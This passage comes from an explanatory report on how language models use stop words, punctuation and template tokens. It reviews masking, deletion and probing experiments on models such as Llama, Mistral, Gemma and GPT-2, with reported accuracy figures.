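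A small loss doesn't show that a group of tokens holds nothing useful, because other tokens may hold the same information. The better evidence for stop words comes from a test that left only a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens visible. Mistral scored 70.8% with ten stop-word tokens, 58.0% with ten content tokens and 76.3% with ten template tokens. Llama 2 7B scored 53.4%, 43.4% and 57.2%, respectively. Stop-word tokens were therefore more useful than the same number of content tokens. If the stop-word group still included line breaks, though, they may account for much of its advantage.

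Two chat versions of Llama 2 also did far worse with the template tokens hidden than with either of the other groups hidden. The gap was much smaller for the one recent model, Gemma 3 4B from 2025, than for the 2023 models. On three of the tasks, Gemma averaged 85.6% with the content hidden, 86.0% with the stop words hidden and 81.4% with the template hidden. Bai and colleagues give no score for Gemma with everything visible.

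### The same words deleted

Bai and colleagues also deleted each group from the text of the examples. For Llama 33B, the two methods give quite different results.

| Group | Loss when hidden | Loss when hidden, line breaks visible | Loss when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1.5 points | not applicable | 11.2 points |
| Stop words | 4.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Template | 32.7 | 9.2 | 18.6 |

The contrast for content words is the best evidence in the paper that information moves from one token to another. The model did much worse when the articles' content words were missing from the text, but it barely needed to attend to those words once it had processed the articles, so other tokens must have picked up the information it needed. These need not have been stop words, since the template tokens and the answers were visible too. Part of the 11-point loss may also have occurred simply because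 an article reduced to commas and "the" is a very strange example to learn from.

Deleting stop words from the examples barely reduced performance, as Gu and colleagues also found when they deleted stop words from task definitions accompanied by examples. The model can evidently store the information elsewhere when these words are missing.

Template tokens have a more obvious function, marking where an article ends and an answer begins. When Bai and colleagues deleted them from the test item as well as the examples, accuracy fell to zero, probably because the model had no cue to produce an answer. The wording of the tokens also matters. Replacing "Article:" and "Answer:" with two random strings lowered Llama 33B's average from 81.6% to 68.2%, and using different strings in each example lowered it to 64.2%. Llama 7B's average fell from 74.8% to 15.5% and 11.6%, respectively.

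### Reading earlier text back from a single token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested more directly what a stop word holds. They took the representations of one token from all the layers of a model, combined them into a single list of numbers $e_i$, and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. The score for the token at position *i* is

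$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. A low score means that the earlier text is easy to recover. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, determiners (such as "the"), prepositions and punctuation had the lowest scores, and nouns and adjectives had the highest.

This is good evidence, from models that read left to right, that function words hold information about the preceding text. It doesn't show that the models use that information, because a program trained to extract information can find things that the original model doesn't use.

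Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted words from benchmark questions. Removing stop words lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 43.0% to 36.5%, and removing only the articles lowered it to 41.5%. But deleting a word also removes whatever it contributed to the question's meaning. So they had GPT-4o remove only the words and punctuation marks it judged safe to delete, and accuracy still fell, to 40.3%. This result is more persuasive, though GPT-4o could have misjudged some words. On a test with long passages, Mistral 7B scored slightly lower after GPT-4o's selective deletions (31.2%) than after the removal of every stop word and punctuation mark (31.4%), which suggests that something went wrong in the editing.

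The loss on MMLU is consistent with the tiny loss that Bai and colleagues found, because they deleted words from worked examples and left the test item alone, while the MMLU prompts had no examples and the deletions affected the question itself.

*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting "the" made almost no difference to question answering, while deleting "a" did harm. The paper suggests that models store intermediate results in words with little meaning. Deletion alone can't test that idea, and the idea doesn't explain why "a" would be better storage than "the".

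### Differences between models

Experiments that remove punctuation inside the model give different results for different models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set token representations to zero in one layer at a time. In the later layers of GPT-2, an early language model, full stops and question marks were sufficient, because performance stayed high when only they remained, and necessary, because performance collapsed when only they were removed. In DeepSeek, punctuation was necessary only in the first layer. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer.

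Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found similar variation in small models without instruction tuning. They replaced either function words or the same number of content words with line breaks and measured how much less probable a later content word became. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions lowered the later word's probability more than replacing content words did at 16 of the 21 distances tested. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, no type of function word had a larger effect than content words at more than 38% of distances.

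Using line breaks as the replacement may have hidden some of the effect. Bai and colleagues found that line breaks hold useful information, so a model might store in the line break what it would otherwise have stored in the preposition. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that line breaks are not neutral and recommend a rare token instead.

They also increased the attention models gave function words, by 16 to 24% in the cases they checked, but predictions did not improve reliably in any model. They infer that a function word's value depends on what its representation holds, not on how much attention it receives. That is plausible, but a model may already give these words about the right amount of attention, in which case adding more wouldn't help even if attention were essential.

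### Models trained on altered English

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, studied how function words help a model learn grammar. They altered about 76 million words of English Wikipedia in several ways and trained a new copy of GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, on each version. Their list of 116 function words covered determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs, but not pronouns or "not".

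The researchers then tested the models on pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They altered the test sentences the same way as the training text and left out tests in which a function word decides the answer.

| Function words in training | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | "a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden" | 72.7% |
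| Only five different words | "the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden" | 70.9% |
| Ten invented forms of each word | "thi dog wist happily chasing que dog ap tho garden" | 69.7% |
| Moved within the phrase | "a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden" | 69.7% |
| Chosen to fit only the next word | "by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden" | 67.4% |
| Chosen at random | "by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden" | 67.0% |
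| None | "dog happily chasing dog garden" | 60.7% |

Even random function words were better than none, perhaps because they still marked where phrases begin. Natural function words were best, which suggests that models also learn what kind of phrase each word introduces.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the trained models still relied on function words by deleting the words from the test sentences or masking them. Masking left the words in place but blocked attention to and from them. Deletion lowered accuracy more than masking did, most of all for the model trained on natural English.

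Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to position. After masking, "dog" and "garden" still have two positions between them where "in the" stood, which preserves the information that something separates them. Deletion puts the two words side by side, which almost never happens in the model's training text. A further test could separate these effects by deleting the stop words but keeping the other words' original position numbers.

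This masking is harsher than that used by Bai and colleagues. Their stop words could gather information before the researchers hid them, while a function word that can't attend to anything never gathers any. The result shows that an empty placeholder is better than a missing word, at least for judging grammar, but it is only weak evidence about what function words store. The masking results also varied a lot between training runs, and the largest average drop, in the model trained on invented forms, wasn't statistically significant.

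### The topic of a medical abstract

In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) traced how function words gain information from layer to layer. They used 928 medical abstracts, each from one of 15 specialties such as cardiology or psychiatry. At every layer, they averaged the representations of all the determiners, pronouns and prepositions in each abstract and trained a simple classifier to predict the specialty from that average. They did the same for content words (common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs).

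In the early layers, content words predicted an abstract's topic much better than function words did, as one would expect when the abstract names the disease it is about. Around layer 19, both classifiers became more accurate, but the one for function words improved much more sharply, until words like "the", "it" and "of" were almost as informative about the topic as the words that name it.

The two models in this test, ModernBERT and BigBird, are text encoders. They turn a text into representations for other programs to use, and the representation of each word can draw on the words before and after it. In "the tumour", the representation of "the" can therefore include information about "tumour". In a chat model, it can draw on everything earlier in the abstract but not on later words, which is why Vallisa and colleagues left chat models out of this test.

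The classifier also used the average of all the function words in an abstract, so a single "the" may hold much less. Like the reconstruction experiment, this one shows that the information is present but not that the model needs it. To test that, researchers would have to hide the function words in the later layers and see whether the model did worse on a task that depends on the topic.

### Instructions without examples

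Together, these experiments suggest that a stop word can be replaceable in the text and still hold information that a model uses once the word is there. They don't show that stop words matter more than content words, or that adding extra ones to a prompt would help.

The evidence is especially thin for an instruction on its own. Bai and colleagues never hid the instruction, because they considered it essential, and they warn that their findings may not apply to prompts without examples. The closest test on newer models is Jiang and colleagues' erasure experiment, where erasing a word the model had labeled irrelevant did no harm on average. But they erased words from arithmetic problems, not from an instruction, and only one at a time, so other words could have carried the same information.

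This report has no comparable results for the chat models in use in late 2026. Outside researchers can't hide representations inside commercial models, but they could run the test on open ones. They would give a model an instruction such as the one about French cities, with no examples, and compare deleting each stop word with hiding its representation. They would also need to leave the line breaks and the markers around the user's message visible, since without examples these may carry the information that "Answer:" carried for Llama.
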